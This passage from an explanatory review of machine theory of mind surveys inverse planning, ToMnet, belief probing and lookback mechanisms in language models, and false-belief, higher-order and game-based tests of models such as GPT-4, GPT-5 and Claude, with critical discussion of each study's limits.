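The 2009 models assumed that the agent being watched could see everything, so they could infer its goals but could not attribute a false belief to it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption. People watched animations in which a student, drawn as a triangle, leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck.

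Sixteen people watched this and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find behind the building. They judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected the Mexican truck. No Mexican truck appears on the screen, but if he had liked Korean food best he would have had no reason to walk on, and if he had liked Lebanese best he would have stayed when he found that truck.

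The model of Baker and colleagues reaches the same conclusion by extending the formula for the drawers to include what the student sees:

P(beliefs, desire, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation).

In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and picks a route by weighing the food he expects against a small penalty for every step. The observer considers many possible combinations of initial beliefs and preferences, and favours those that would probably have produced the route he took. Because the observer is also uncertain about the situation, it can use the same calculation to learn about the world. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there whose food he prefers to Korean.

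The model's ratings closely matched people's in two experiments covering many such scenes. Baker and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of the model. The first assumed that the student always knew which trucks were where, so it could not easily explain why he would walk all the way to a truck he didn't want. The second assumed that walking took no effort, so a long detour no longer counted as a sign of strong desire. The third left out mental states and predicted ratings directly from cues such as whether the student moved towards a truck, using 10 adjustable weights in one experiment and 48 in the other. Baker and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that each component of the full model contributes to its performance.

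This is good evidence about how people interpret simple movements, but weaker evidence that the method would reveal what a real student believes, because the triangle had no actual beliefs to check the model's answers against. The researchers also chose β to fit the participants' ratings. And three trucks can park in two spots in only a handful of ways, so the program could list every possible belief about them, which would be impossible for a nurse's beliefs about a hospital.

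### Agents that model each other

The student with the food trucks pays no attention to whoever is watching him, but people often consider their observers. Suppose the colleague at the desk knows that somebody else wants the last pen and is watching where she looks. She might open the key drawer first to mislead him, and he would be fooled if he relied on the calculation above. To recognize the deception, he has to consider what she expects him to conclude.

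The usual mathematical starting point is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that acts step by step without knowing everything about its surroundings. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, revises these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most total reward. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to the interactive POMDP, in which the agent is also uncertain about other agents' minds. A level-0 agent tracks only the world, a level-1 agent also tracks what a level-0 agent might believe, and so on. Baker et al. place their observer at level 1. The colleague who bluffs is at level 2 because she models a level-1 observer, and anyone who recognizes her bluff has to be at level 3.

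The number of combinations an agent has to consider grows extremely fast with its level. In the two-drawer example, there are only two possible arrangements of pens and keys. If the program stores probabilities in steps of 0.1, a level-0 agent can have 11 different beliefs about the arrangement, from 0 to 1. A level-1 agent has to consider 2 × 11 = 22 combinations of an arrangement and a level-0 belief. Its own belief divides ten tenths among those 22 combinations, which can be done in about 44 million ways. A level-2 agent has to consider each of those 44 million beliefs with each arrangement, which makes about 89 million combinations. At level 3 the number of combinations has 74 digits, and allowing agents to have different goals would increase it further.

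Planning further ahead also takes more computation. With two possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each action, there are 8 different plans for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five, and the agent has to solve such a planning problem for every mind it models. Practical programs therefore stop at a low level, consider only a few candidate minds or plan only a few steps ahead. Stopping at level 1 would barely affect a hospital robot, since nurses rarely try to deceive it about where they are going, but it would seriously weaken a poker program, whose opponents bluff.

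### ToMnet: learning to model agents by watching them

Someone has to write the planning model and the priors for inverse planning by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to have a neural network learn the equivalent by watching many agents. Their network, ToMnet, sees recordings of an agent in earlier mazes, the agent's moves so far in the current maze, and the current layout. It is never given the agent's reward function or told which agent it is watching. It has three parts:

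1. The character net turns each earlier recording into a list of numbers and adds the lists together, which gives a summary of what this agent is like.
2. The mental state net combines that summary with the agent's recent moves to give a second summary, of the agent's current state of mind.
3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the layout, and outputs the probability of each possible next move, of the agent taking each object, and of it visiting each square.

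The researchers train all three parts together so that the network assigns higher probabilities to what agents actually do. Because the network is trained on many agents, it learns what agents tend to do and how to adapt quickly to a new one. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this second ability meta-learning, or learning to learn.

The mazes were 11-by-11 grids containing coloured objects. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents incurred a large penalty for moving, so they generally went for the nearest object. If an agent took a long route to an orange object in the observations given to ToMnet, the network predicted that the agent would head for orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network's estimate of its preference was less certain. The food-truck model draws the same kind of conclusion from the effort of walking, but nobody had programmed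 that principle into ToMnet. In another experiment, with agents that could see but had no memory, ToMnet separated those that explored by following the wall on their right from those that followed the wall on their left, a grouping the researchers hadn't known about.

The false-belief test used agents that could see only the 5 by 5 squares around them. An agent that liked blue objects had to reach a star first, and it passed a blue object on the way. As it stepped on the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened in view, the agent became much less likely to go back to where the blue object had been. If it happened out of view, the agent set off for the old spot, just as Sally goes to her basket. ToMnet, which could see the whole maze and every swap, predicted both patterns. It did about as well even when its training had never included a swap.

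A network could get this result by learning that changes more than two squares away don't affect what an agent does next. Rabinowitz and colleagues mixed agents with different fields of view, so a single fixed distance would no longer work and ToMnet had to infer from an agent's past behaviour how far it could see. Its predictions still followed the real differences between agents, though it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant changes. But sight was the only way an agent could find out about a swap, whereas a nurse could also hear about the insulin from a colleague. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a network that represents what agents believe from one that has learned how close a change must be to affect each agent.

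To get explicit statements about beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They doubt that this method would scale up, because people's beliefs can't be read out directly, and nobody could predict another person's beliefs about everything. The reports are also slightly odd things to predict, since they did not guide the agents' moves.

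The experiments were also simplified in that ToMnet saw the whole maze, unlike a robot in a corridor, and only watched, making no decisions of its own. It also specialises in the agents it has trained on. When the researchers trained it on agents with rigid habits and tested it on more random ones, its predictions got worse, so a robot that had watched only the day staff might misjudge the night staff. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) adds that it needs a lot of training data. Once trained, however, it predicts in one pass through the network, while inverse planning has to search through possible minds each time. Later researchers have kept the basic design. *ToMCAT* (2025), for example, extends it to teams, with one network that predicts several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

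### Probing language models for beliefs

Language models have no built-in character net or mental state net, but they answer many false-belief questions correctly, and researchers disagree about why. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the worry that some models have simply memorised well-known tests. One way to investigate is to examine what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

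As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text by a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Components called attention heads let it copy information from earlier pieces of text to later ones. A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read something off these numbers. Typically it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x·θ + b))),

where x is the list of numbers, θ a list of weights and b a constant, and p is the probability that, say, a character in the story holds a particular belief. Researchers choose θ and b using stories for which they know the answer, then test the probe on new stories. If such a simple formula succeeds, the information must already be there in a fairly accessible form.

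*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early study of this kind. According to a later summary in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), Zhu and colleagues found that simple probes could read the beliefs of different agents, and that altering the corresponding numbers substantially changed how well the models did on theory-of-mind questions.

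*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with models that take in video as well as text. The videos show two characters moving among three rooms on a small grid. A character who closes a door can no longer see what happens on the other side, so its beliefs may go out of date. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head to judge whether statements about the story were right, either from the character's point of view or from that of someone who had seen everything. The probes succeeded on many heads in the middle and later layers, but not in the first layers. Shifting the activations of the most informative heads in the direction the probes had found also improved the models' answers.

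A probe can read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Changing the activations and seeing different answers is better evidence of use, since it shows that something at that location affects the output, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a story to an answer.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues tried to trace the whole process by which a language model infers what a character believes. They wrote simple stories, each with two characters, two containers and two contents. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. They asked the model what one character believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. They tested three models from 2024 that anyone can download, all of which answered more than 80 per cent of these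 questions correctly, and focused on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

They found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a lookback. It works rather like a cloakroom, where an attendant pins one copy of a number to your coat and gives you the other, and later uses your ticket to find the coat. For the question of what Bob believes is in the bottle, the steps are:

1. As it reads the story, the model marks each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink.
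2. Where it reads "beer", it stores the marks "first character" and "first container" next to the mark "first drink".
3. When it reads the question, it brings forward the marks for Bob and the bottle, finds the place in the story where both match, and retrieves "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. It then uses "first drink" as a second ticket and retrieves the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

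If the question is about Bob and the cup, no place in the story has both marks, and the right answer is "unknown".

The main evidence comes from interventions in which the researchers run the model on two stories and, partway through the first run, replace some of its internal numbers with those from the second. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink it mentions. The researchers copy the numbers at the last piece of text before the answer. If they copy them after layer 56, the model answers "tea", so by then the numbers must contain the word itself. If they copy them between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", the first drink in the first story.

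Beer is the first drink in the first story, but it is the wrong answer to both questions and does not appear in the second story. One would expect this answer if the copied numbers represented "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. Learned associations between certain words and certain answers would not explain it. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

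The researchers also tested the cloakroom idea by swapping the order marks on the characters and containers early in the process. The answers mostly stayed the same, which makes sense if the swap changes the number on the coat and the number on the ticket together. When they repeated the swap but kept the numbers stored with the drinks unchanged, so that only the ticket changed, the model fetched the wrong drink.

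Some stories add that one character can see what the other does. In these, the model appears to use a further lookback to give the observer access to what the observed character knows. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which a character couldn't see the other's actions and copied in the model's internal numbers from a version in which she could. Copying only the numbers for the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those for the question changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both were copied, as one would expect if the lookback had to match information from the sentence with information from the question. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but suggest that it is the observed character's order mark.

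The resulting record looks a lot like the table in minimal mindreading, with an entry for what each person has encountered. The model works out this record separately for each character, and its answers depend on it. The model is therefore doing more than recalling memorised answers, which counts against the view that language models only imitate the wording of theory-of-mind tests.

The stories limit what we can conclude. The instructions state that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and the text states who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer that a person in another room misses things. The stories also contain no false beliefs. Bob, for example, doesn't know what is in Carla's cup, but he isn't mistaken about it. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in an existing set of stories that does include false beliefs, but they could run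 only some of their tests on it and call that evidence preliminary.

Lookbacks seem to be general bookkeeping. Other researchers had already found order marks when studying how models track which object goes with which person, a task that doesn't involve beliefs. A sceptic could raise this as an objection, but it is a weak one, because a person may also use ordinary memory to keep track of who knows what. The more serious question is whether the model applies the bookkeeping correctly when the story doesn't say who saw what, and these experiments were not designed to answer it.

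### A formal definition of machine theory of mind

Inverse planning, ToMnet and lookbacks have so little in common that it is fair to ask whether they are attempts at the same thing. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that researchers have been working on parts of the problem without having defined it. His definition has two stages:

f: agents → models, and m: situations → insights.

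The process f takes an agent, or a class of agents such as nurses, and produces a model m of how that agent thinks. The model m takes the situation the agent is in and produces "insights", which might be what the agent intends, what it will do next or how it feels. Both can change over time as the observer gains experience. The existing methods fit this scheme with varying ease:

| | How it gets a model of the agent (f) | What the model produces (m) |
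|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | Researchers write the planning model and the priors | Probabilities of beliefs, desires and percepts |
| ToMnet | The character net summarises the agent's past behaviour | Predicted moves, and beliefs if it has trained on belief reports |
| Lookbacks | The language model records what each character did or saw as it reads | The word that answers a question about a belief |

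Cuzzolin adds eight principles drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI. A machine theory of mind should, for example, keep learning throughout its life, learn from both watching and interacting, handle beliefs about beliefs, and represent its own uncertainty. It should also look for new evidence when it can't decide between explanations. A friend tapping on the table may be bored or worried, and a tactful question might settle which. In the drawer example, the observer would have learned far more about the colleague's beliefs by asking what she was looking for than by watching her open another drawer at random.

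No existing approach meets all of these standards. Cuzzolin finds that Bayesian methods handle uncertainty well but rarely continue to learn, and he shares the doubts of Rabinowitz and colleagues about training on people's "true" mental states, which are hardly ever available. He also holds that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should start by imagining what the observer would do in the agent's place, at least if the two are similar enough. This is sensible for a child meeting another child, but a delivery robot has so little in common with a nurse that it would do better to start from what other nurses have done.

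The definition is too broad. A horoscope column meets it by assigning people to twelve classes and offering insights about each, because the definition doesn't require the insights to be true. Cuzzolin's principles would exclude the column because it doesn't learn from its failures. They do less to exclude Trautman's crowd robot, which predicts a pedestrian's path through a scene. Cuzzolin says that theory of mind differs from predicting trajectories because it also explains why people act as they do, but the definition doesn't specify what counts as an insight, so a predicted path would qualify. A stricter version could add the functional test of awareness, which requires the insights to depend on what the agent has seen. The food-truck model would pass this test, but the crowd robot would fail it.

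## Tests of belief attribution in language models

Researchers can test a language model much as Wimmer and Perner tested children, by telling it a story and asking what one of the characters believes. But a child usually hears the story for the first time, whereas a language model has probably processed many copies of the Sally-Anne story during training, often with an explanation of why Sally goes to her basket. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of belief attribution when it comes from the model.

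### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the dispute in February 2023 with the first version of a paper suggesting that language models might have acquired something like theory of mind as a by-product of learning language. In the 2024 version, he tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks he had written. Each task has one short story in which a character holds a false belief, three closely matched stories in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right.

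The oldest models solved none of the tasks, and two models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20 per cent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies.

Someone guessing between two answers would get all eight stories right only once in 256 attempts, so luck can't explain these scores. Requiring all eight correct answers also makes the models look further apart than they are on single stories. If errors were independent, a model that got 82 per cent of stories right would solve about 20 per cent of the tasks, and one that got 96.5 per cent right would solve about 75 per cent.

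Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, replied the same month. He altered false-belief stories in ways that would hardly trouble an adult, and a GPT-3 model that could pass the originals failed the new versions. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, have since written new stories on the same principles. In one, a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains children's toys. Someone who finds the box and reads the label should expect shoes, but not if the box is see-through, if a trusted friend has told him about the toys, or if he packed the toys and wrote the label himself. A model that has only learned to answer with whatever is on the label will get all three altered stories wrong.

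Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. His results are still fairly consistent with Kosinski's. Kosinski's true-belief stories serve a similar purpose to Ullman's alterations, and the best models of the GPT-3 generation failed four-fifths of the tasks that included them. GPT-4 did much better, but its 75 per cent score with Kosinski's controls doesn't show that Ullman's alterations would have no effect on it.

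### Contamination, shortcuts and control questions

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model can then give the right answer from memory. Outsiders usually can't check for this because most companies don't publish their training data. Writing new stories helps, but a new story about a flower and a suitcase still has the same plot as an old one about chocolate and a basket.

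A shortcut is a rule that produces right answers without using what the character believes, such as always naming the place where Sally first hid the object. Control questions are matched questions on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, such as one in which Sally watches the object being moved.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, took unusual care over both problems. They tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 192 stories by Sean Trott and colleagues, consisting of 12 basic stories in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the main character sees the object being moved, whether the last sentence mentions her thoughts ("thinks the book is in the") or only her action ("goes to get the book from the"), and the order in which the text mentions the two places. The researchers took a model's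 answer to be whichever place it gave the higher probability as the next word. They also searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models and found that it didn't contain the stories.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the first stage of training. Size is the number of adjustable values in the network.

| Size | Misses the move, "thinks" | Sees the move, "thinks" | Misses the move, "goes" | Sees the move, "goes" |
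|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 75 | 25 | 77 |
| 7 billion | 56 | 69 | 4 | 100 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 19 | 54 | 90 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 35 | 83 | 75 |

The two larger models scored higher than people on the false-belief stories, of which people got 83 per cent right. That result alone does not show that the models understand false beliefs better than people do, because a model that always named the original place would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second. The 13-billion model comes close to that. With "goes", the 7-billion model almost always names the place where the object is now.

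Adding the two scores for the same wording and subtracting 100 gives a rough measure of how far a model's answers depend on what the character saw. The result is 0 for a model that always names the same place and 100 for a perfect one. With "goes", it rises with model size, from 2 to 4, 44 and 58. With "thinks", the corresponding results are 4, 25, 13 and 33. So the two largest models respond to what the character saw, but much of this is hidden when the wording uses "thinks", which shifts their answers towards the original place.

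Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word "thinks". When Alex believes that Bo went to the store and we know that Bo did, we normally say that Alex "knows" it. We tend to say "thinks" when we are unsure or believe Alex is wrong. A model trained on our writing could therefore learn that what follows "thinks" is often false. To test this, they measured the difference in one OLMo 2 model's internal activations between "thinks" and "goes" versions of the same stories. When they added this difference to the activations for a "goes" story, the model got more false-belief stories right and more true-belief stories wrong, as if the story had said "thinks".

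People's answers shift in a similar direction, and adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, but the effect is much larger in the models. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions reduced the effect somewhat, while training to reason step by step increased it.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Figures that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, and de Haan and colleagues reprint, suggest that commercial reasoning models can share the bias Kouwenhoven's team found. The figures come from a reworded version of ToMi, a large set of computer-generated stories like the Sally-Anne story. GPT-4o, which answers directly, got 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief questions right.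 OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got all of the false-belief questions right but only 36 per cent of the true-belief questions.

Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to work out the answers to the hardest questions in the original ToMi. The program's answers matched the official ones on all 550 questions that depend on a difference in belief, but on only 68 per cent of the other 1,448. Earlier researchers had also reported inconsistent answers in this set.

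De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini), and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them answered the questions about the standard Sally-Anne stories correctly, except that Grok-3-mini missed one about what one character thinks another believes. The new stories modelled on Ullman's alterations were harder. Claude scored 10 out of 14 points on them with reasoning and 7 without.

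Without reasoning, Claude answered that a man who had packed toys in a shoe box and written "nike shoes" on it himself would believe that it contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps models find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. That is plausible, although Claude may also have taken the question "Why?" as a hint that its first answer was wrong. The difference between 10 and 7 is also quite uncertain, because there were only seven stories with two questions about each.

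Almost all the models failed on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is now in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes back, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. In the other story, the flower is moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 scored at least half marks.

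De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because one has to picture the room. But Claude's summary of its own reasoning called the suitcase story a "classic false belief task", which sounds more like a learned pattern overriding the details. Adding a sentence saying that Adu can see the flower from the door would test this. If the models then answered correctly, their problem was picturing the room, and if they still named the chest, it was the learned pattern. The question is also slightly unfair, because asking where Adu will "look for" the flower suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. It would help to know how many people give the expected answer.

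### FANToM and its 2026 rerun

Real conversations are less tidy than these stories. In 2023 Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published FANToM, a set of written conversations in which people come and go. Someone might leave, miss a piece of news and come back later. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers several kinds of question about the news:

- what a particular person believes about it;
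- who would be able to answer a question about it;
- who has had access to it.

The belief questions about a piece of news all depend on who was present when it was shared. Kim's team therefore used a strict score, which gives credit only for answering all of them correctly. Graduate students scored 87.5 per cent on this measure, while GPT-4, the highest-scoring model, scored 12.3 per cent.

In 2026 an individual researcher reran part of FANToM with newer models and posted the results informally online. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Much of the improvement seems to have come with reasoning models. In Kim's results from 2025, GPT-4o scored 11.1 per cent on FANToM's strictest measure, while o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 44.4.

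The rerun used 174 sets of questions instead of the original 870, so GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about seven points. It also used another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to mark the answers, whereas the original software matched words and compared text similarity. The new marker may be more accurate, but it makes the comparison with 2023 less exact, and the students' score still comes from the original study. These changes are unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 67, but they make the remaining 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the students less certain.

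The models did best when they could choose between two statements about what someone believes, and worse when they had to list everyone who knew something. In one plain mistake, Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard Josue's story about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, which Josue told before Nathaniel arrived. In another, from a different conversation, GPT-5.5 left a man called Cash off its list, although he had heard enough to belong on it. The researcher saw this as part of a tendency to leave people out unless the text explicitly shows that they know. A system that made these errors while helping to run meetings would fail to brief people like Nathaniel and would tell people like Cash things they had already heard.

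At least one of the official answers is doubtful. Collin describes his family's New Year tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. The model answered that he believes she does, which makes more sense if he has mistaken her for Elena. A better test would include a question about whom Collin thinks he is talking to, so that a marker could distinguish a different reading of the conversation from a failure to follow it.

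### Beliefs about beliefs

A question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is second-order, because it concerns a belief about a belief. A third-order question adds another person, and so on. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had reached adult level on higher-order theory of mind, which such questions test.

You and colleagues argue that counting how often "thinks" appears in a question about beliefs overstates the question's difficulty. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch the cake go into the cupboard and see each other watching, then Amy thinks that Ben thinks that Carol thinks that Dan thinks it is in the cupboard. A question about where Amy thinks the others think the cake is has four levels, but a model can answer it by tracking a single event or just naming the cake's location.

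They therefore count events. Take a version with three people:

1. Amy, Ben and Carol all see the cake go into the fridge.
2. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben see it go into the cupboard.
3. Ben leaves, and Amy puts it in the oven.

Amy thinks that the cake is in the oven, because of event 3. She thinks that Ben thinks it is in the cupboard, because of event 2, and that Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge, because of event 1. In general, let s₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, s₂ the latest that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on up to sₖ. The effective order of the question is

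r = the number of different events among s₁, …, sₖ.

Here r is 3, the most that a third-order question can have. In the version where everyone watches together, r is 1.

Few existing questions have an effective order as high as their stated order. Hi-ToM, a well-known set from 2023, has 120 fourth-order questions, but only three have an effective order of four. A model can answer 85 per cent of the 120 correctly by answering a shorter question or by saying where the object really is. You and colleagues also examined the stories used by Street's team and found no statement with an effective order above three. Adult-level scores on those stories are therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish four or five levels of belief.

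You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions whose effective order matches their wording, and tested four models on them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had to answer directly.

| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
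| Average of all four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The small rise at fifth order may come from a shortcut. Each further level takes the answer back to an earlier event, as in the cake story, so a model that just names one of the first places mentioned will sometimes be right.

The low scores reflect the test conditions as much as the models. With reasoning switched on, the same four models averaged 60.5 per cent at fourth order and 57.9 at fifth. People also found the questions very hard. In a small pilot with three stories, human participants answered only 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions correctly, against 41.7 per cent of comparable questions that allowed shortcuts. But they could not reread the stories while answering, and the models had access to the full text, so these figures don't show whether people or models are better at this kind of reasoning.

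When two open-weight models got fourth-order questions wrong, their answers were often right answers to a shorter question. This was true of three-quarters of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and half of Qwen3-32B's. In the cake story, a model would make this mistake by answering "the cupboard" when asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. When You and colleagues blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time, the paragraph that settled the full question mattered most in cases where the models had answered correctly. If they had answered a shorter question by mistake, the paragraph that settled that question usually mattered most.

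To avoid these mistakes, You and colleagues had the models turn each story into a list of who learned what and who knew that they had learned it, then used an ordinary program to look up the answer. With reasoning on, this raised the average score on fourth-order questions from 60.5 to 83.2 per cent. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered every one correctly, so the remaining errors on that sample came from mistakes in the models' lists. The list resembles the table that an observer keeps in minimal mindreading, but it also records who knows about whose knowledge.

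### Strategic games

Researchers can avoid the trouble with wording by testing prediction in games instead of asking about beliefs. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play two games in which predicting an opponent is an advantage. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A program played the employer and tried to anticipate how the player would respond to the program's choices.

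GPT-5 did about as well as people, with an average payoff of 0.533 per round against their 0.545, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 hardly ever chose to work and averaged only 0.371. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before choosing, its payoff rose to 0.556. It could evidently play well but didn't do so unprompted, much as Claude could explain the shoe box only after being asked why.

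Prompting also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff by more than half, even though its predictions of the employer were worse than chance. The benefit therefore can't all have come from understanding the opponent. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so part of the benefit may have come from being less predictable.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest doesn't model the player, and the others reason one or two steps further about what the player will do. GPT-5 outperformed people against all three and did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But GPT-5 had some advantages. Its prompt listed all the earlier choices, while people had to remember them and had three seconds to choose. Each GPT-5 player also met only one program, whereas people faced all three in turn and had to adjust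 each time.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the choices. In the inspection game, the best-fitting strategy for both people and GPT-5 was to consider how one's own choices influence the opponent. The fit is better evidence of how GPT-5 plays than its score alone. But a simulation of that strategy with GPT-5's settings switched between working and shirking in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5 itself, so the strategy doesn't fully describe how GPT-5 plays.

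### Testing whether a model agrees with itself

All the story tests compare a model's answers with an official answer, which may be wrong or may favour human ways of thinking. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the model's answers with each other instead. They treat a theory of mind as a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Such a theory could differ from the human one, but it should be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it works the same way in different settings) and consistent (its predictions from minds to actions agree with its inferences from actions back to minds).

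In the first test, GPT-4o had to predict which of two containers a man called Jason would open. He is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The test covered every combination of what he likes, what he believes and what is really there. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a model of a rational person who weighs his likes and beliefs against the effort of walking. They agreed better with this model than with one that always predicts "box", which is the right answer in 85 per cent of cases because Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes. GPT-4o therefore identified at least some of the exceptions.

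The second test translated every situation into a choice at a foreign film festival, with waiting in place of walking and genres in place of fruit. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o used one abstract theory, its answers in one setting should have closely predicted its answers in the other. The correlation between settings was fairly high for its inferences about beliefs, at 0.78, but only 0.48 for its predictions of actions and 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

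The two settings may be less equivalent than Muchovej and colleagues assume. Someone might walk 50 steps for an orange but refuse to wait another 85 minutes for a romance, so a good theory could give somewhat different probabilities in the two cases. That could explain part of the mismatch in actions, but it is a poor explanation for a correlation as low as 0.18.

The consistency test avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. It uses the same calculation as inverse planning. Suppose that Jason likes oranges, dislikes apples and believes that the basket holds oranges. A model says there is a 90 per cent chance that he will walk to the basket if he thinks the box holds only apples, and a 5 per cent chance if he thinks it holds only oranges or both fruits. Now it learns that he walked to the basket, and has to say what he believes about the box. If the three beliefs were equally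 likely beforehand, the probability that he thinks it holds only apples should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9.

If the model answers 0.4, then its prediction and its explanation can't both come from the same theory, whatever that theory is.

GPT-4o's inferences fell well short of what its own predictions implied in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues then tried a more forgiving test that doesn't assume the model uses probabilities in this way. They took the beliefs or desires that GPT-4o had inferred from an action, fed them back in and checked whether it predicted that action. GPT-4o often failed to do so. This would be like explaining that Jason walked to the basket because he thought the box was full of apples, then predicting that a man who thinks this will open the box.

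The researchers expect a model with a real theory of mind to score close to the maximum on these tests, but people are not perfectly consistent either, so a human comparison would be useful. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The method is more valuable than the result because a model can't easily pass a consistency test by memorising answers. The test compares the model's answers with its own earlier ones, and researchers can invent as many new settings as they like.

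### Matching human answers and using human computations

Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating theory of mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to ambiguity about what is being tested. Some researchers want to know whether models give the same answers as people, while others want to know whether models reach their answers by the same kind of computation. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the same answer as a person who does long multiplication correctly, but computes it differently.

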